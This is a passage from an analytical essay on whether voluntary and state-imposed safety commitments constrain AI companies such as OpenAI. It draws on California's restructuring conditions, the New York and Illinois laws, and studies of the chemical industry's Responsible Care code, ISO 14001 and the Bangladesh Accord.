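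Bonta had a more direct way to influence OpenAI. The company operates from California and is incorporated in Delaware, and the attorneys general of both states have special powers over nonprofits, as Value the Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* notes. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation without a court fight, so it needed both attorneys general not to object.

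Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, used this bargaining power while the plan was still under review. On 5 September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI's board about harm to ChatGPT users, particularly children, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). They wrote that "whatever safeguards were in place did not work" in two cases that had ended in deaths.

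The attorneys general attached conditions when they let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead that October. Bonta signed a binding agreement that included security commitments and a committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The committee can halt a release. On safety and security matters, the commercial company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' returns. OpenAI must also warn the attorneys general before it makes major governance changes.

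OpenAI had said similar things about its mission for years, but it cannot drop these terms by editing a web page, and a state attorney general can go to court if it ignores them. Unlike the directors who removed Altman in 2023, an attorney general does not have to worry that OpenAI's staff will leave for Microsoft.

The agreement did not prevent the events of July 2026. The agents involved ran on experimental models in a test, and a committee whose strongest power is to stop a release may have little influence over a model nobody is about to release. The committee is also not known to have halted a launch that OpenAI's managers wanted, so the conditions on safety decisions remain untested.

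### New York and Illinois

Barmann notes that Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, although OpenAI and Anthropic both support the bill before it. Two more states have passed laws similar to SB 53, and both laws take effect at the start of 2027.

New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline should get information to officials sooner, but only if the company knows about the incident. In July, OpenAI learned of an incident from the victim.

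From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have examined OpenAI's tests of autonomy, which outsiders had to take on trust. The auditor would still have had to interpret an ambiguous framework, and would have had more reason to accept the company's reading if the company could replace them the following year.

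## What voluntary codes in other industries show

Nobody yet knows how well the Illinois audits will work. Older industries have had voluntary codes for decades, some covering thousands of factories, so researchers can compare participating firms with nonparticipating ones.

Voluntary codes are hard to evaluate mainly because firms choose whether to join. A code that attracts mostly clean firms will look effective even if it changes nothing, and a useful code may look harmful if dirty firms join to improve their image. Researchers call this self-selection, and much of the disagreement between their studies comes from how they handle it.

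### Responsible Care without sanctions

The best-studied code is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association started in 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so accidents at careless firms also hurt the reputations of careful ones.

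The code required little at first, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Every member of the association had to adopt it, and it listed more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much, and could arguably comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress every year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

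King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used a government database to which American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally release. A plant that released more than this counted as dirty for its type.

Firms that polluted more were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code. Toxic releases across the industry fell by nearly half during the period, so many members could truthfully have advertised a big improvement. In the firm-level estimates, however, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2.

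To deal with self-selection, King and Lenox also compared each firm before and after it joined or left the programme. The gap between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

Even that check has weaknesses, because few firms joined or left during the period and some of the data on plants' output were poor. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* says that a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Such errors make a real effect, good or bad, harder to detect.

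### More pollution but fewer accidents

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger handled self-selection differently in the published version of their study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013). They looked for factors that made a firm more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying. In their example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care, but it would not directly make Dow clean up a plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant then became cleaner, the programme would be a likely cause.

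A study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 found that membership in the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to about four years of reductions.

The exact figure is doubtful. In the earlier draft, which measured pollution relative to plant size, the increase was only 7–9% and appeared in only some of the calculations. The method also assumes that plants in the same firm don't share cleaner technology, although Dow might well bring a process from a plant in New Jersey to one in Louisiana. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

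The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. To account for firms choosing whether to join, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which could push a firm to join but should not affect its accidents. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants. Even that reduction is important, because the accidents each killed at least one person or put three in hospital, according to their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

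A code without sanctions seems to have made chemical plants safer but no cleaner. One likely reason is that a serious accident injures a firm's own workers and damages its plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. King and Lenox had suggested that a code could spread good practice without sanctions if the practice also benefited the firm. Chemical companies already wanted to prevent explosions, and the programme may have helped them learn how.

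The industry also gained in reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Companies could therefore benefit from the code even if it did nothing to reduce pollution.

### Outside certification

King and Lenox hoped that outside checks would make the programme work. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported their findings, Terry Yosie defended the industry. He replied that it had already replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with "third-party verification".

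Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that from 2005 members had to hire accredited auditors to inspect their headquarters and plants. Every member had to complete the audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

Because the rule applied to all members at about the same time, researchers could compare changes at members' plants after 2005 with changes at other chemical plants over the same years. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two groups, such as members having polluted more from the start. The published version of the study (2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, also corrected for self-selection, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li,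 Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same rule change to study 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

The accident result is weaker evidence because serious accidents are rare, which makes a modest improvement hard to detect. It is also consistent with the earlier fall in accidents, since it measures only what certification added to an existing programme.

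The emissions result is more disappointing, but the design of the audits may explain it. Auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not whether its pollution was below some limit, so a company with modest goals and good paperwork could pass. Also, by 2002 government rules covered 75% of the code's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so companies already had to do much of what the original code asked.

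Another programme with outside certification had better results. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2003) analysed about 3,800 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved their compliance with government regulations. This slightly weakens the argument that the chemical programme's audits were to blame, because the trade association modelled those audits on ISO 14001.

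The studies measured different outcomes, though, since a facility can obey regulations without polluting less. Facilities also volunteered for ISO 14001 certification, while members of Responsible Care had to get certified or leave. Evidence on whether ISO 14001 reduces pollution is mixed. Vidovic and colleagues point to two careful studies that found a reduction and another that found a weak effect toward more pollution.

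### Expulsion, inspection and threats

If a trade association expels members that break its code, bad firms may choose not to join. Lenox and Nash tested this in 2003 by comparing the programmes of four trade associations, using a sample of over 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. They studied which firms chose to join instead of trying to remove the effect of that choice from their results.

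According to the summary of results in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003), dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members. Lenox compares membership to insurance, because a firm with a bad record can use it to show regulators or a court that it followed normal practice. Membership is worth less as insurance if the firm could be publicly expelled.

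Lenox reasonably presents the link to expulsion as speculation, since the four programmes compared probably differed in many other ways. The result is also about which firms joined, not whether they improved afterwards. Expulsion has a limit too, because a firm that expects to be punished can leave first. An AI company can similarly delete a promise before it becomes inconvenient.

Government support can make a voluntary code harder to escape. King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to inspect one another's plants. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article, King concludes that effective programmes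 use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out when a facility's promise to police itself led to better compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment.

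Short and Toffel found that facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to do what they had promised, so self-regulation was least useful at the facilities that most needed it. They conclude that it can't replace ordinary enforcement. But regulators don't choose which facilities to watch at random, so some of the apparent benefit of close inspection may come from other differences between facilities.

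Their finding about threats can be reconciled with King and Lenox's case for sanctions if a government punishes firms for breaking a promise but does not force them to make it. A firm that promises only to escape a penalty may do as little as it can. This is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's agreement with California, which it signed because it needed the attorney general's cooperation. Regular inspection would matter more for that agreement than for a promise OpenAI had volunteered.

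### Factory audits and the Bangladesh Accord

Clothing brands have relied on voluntary codes for their suppliers since the 1990s. Normally the brand pays for an audit, keeps the report private and decides for itself what to do about a bad one. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had inspected factories in the building under such a code, but their inspections did not cover whether the building was structurally sound.

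The next month brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which was legally binding. Independent engineers inspected the factories, and the Accord published their reports. Brands had to stop buying from a factory that refused to make repairs, and had to help make the repairs affordable. Unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke the agreement. They did so twice, and in January 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle.

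Factories under the Accord fixed most of the hazards that the engineers found, but the binding terms may not be the only reason. The brands that signed may have cared more about safety than others, and every exporter in Bangladesh was under pressure after Rana Plaza. A group of mostly North American companies ran a separate inspection programme, without unions as parties to the agreement, and also reported that its factories had made most of their repairs. The Accord is good evidence that a binding agreement can work, but weaker evidence of how much the legal force added.

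In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) found statistical evidence that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply, depending partly on how closely customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected. Every firm studied had a certificate, so the differences in compliance can't come from which firms decided to get one. But demanding customers may have picked better suppliers in the first place.

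### How much applies to AI

These studies were possible because somebody measured the same thing at many factories every year. King and Lenox had 22,476 yearly observations of factories and warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. There are only a few leading AI companies, and no public database records how dangerous their models are.

Some AI promises resemble a promise to cut emissions. A company has to repeatedly publish safety reports, report incidents and protect its model weights, so outsiders with enough access could build up a record of whether it does. Short and Toffel's finding about close inspection probably applies fairly well to these promises.

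A promise not to release a dangerous model is more like a promise not to have a serious accident. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's main estimate implies about 4.3 accidents a year per 100 plants without Responsible Care, and 1.3 with it. If ten AI companies had accidents at those rates, the chance that none of them had an accident in a given year would be about 64% without the code and 88% with it. A year without accidents would therefore be very weak evidence that the code worked, even though the code prevented more than two thirds of accidents.

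A company could also follow its framework for 20 ordinary launches, when doing so is easy, and abandon it for the one model that is both dangerous and far ahead of its rivals. Its compliance rate over the first 20 launches would not predict this. The prospect of a fine might deter the company, but a fine imposed after the release could not undo the harm.

The research on certification is easier to apply to AI companies because it depends on what an auditor examines. Anthropic's yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures resembles the chemical industry's audits, which had no measurable effect on pollution. METR went further in its reviews of Anthropic and examined whether the evidence supported the company's conclusions about risk. The Illinois audits could resemble either kind of review.

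Self-selection will be harder to correct for in AI. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in industries with a few large firms, nearly all of them usually adopt a code at about the same time, which leaves no good comparison group. Roughly the same thing happened with the White House pledge, and the early signatories' higher scores may only reflect that most of them were large developers.

The contrast between accidents and pollution may be the most useful result for judging AI companies' promises. A company loses valuable property if someone steals its model weights, so it has its own reasons to learn about security from others, and a voluntary code could help. Delaying a profitable model, however, mostly protects other people. So does cutting pollution, and researchers found that the chemical industry's code had no measurable effect on it.
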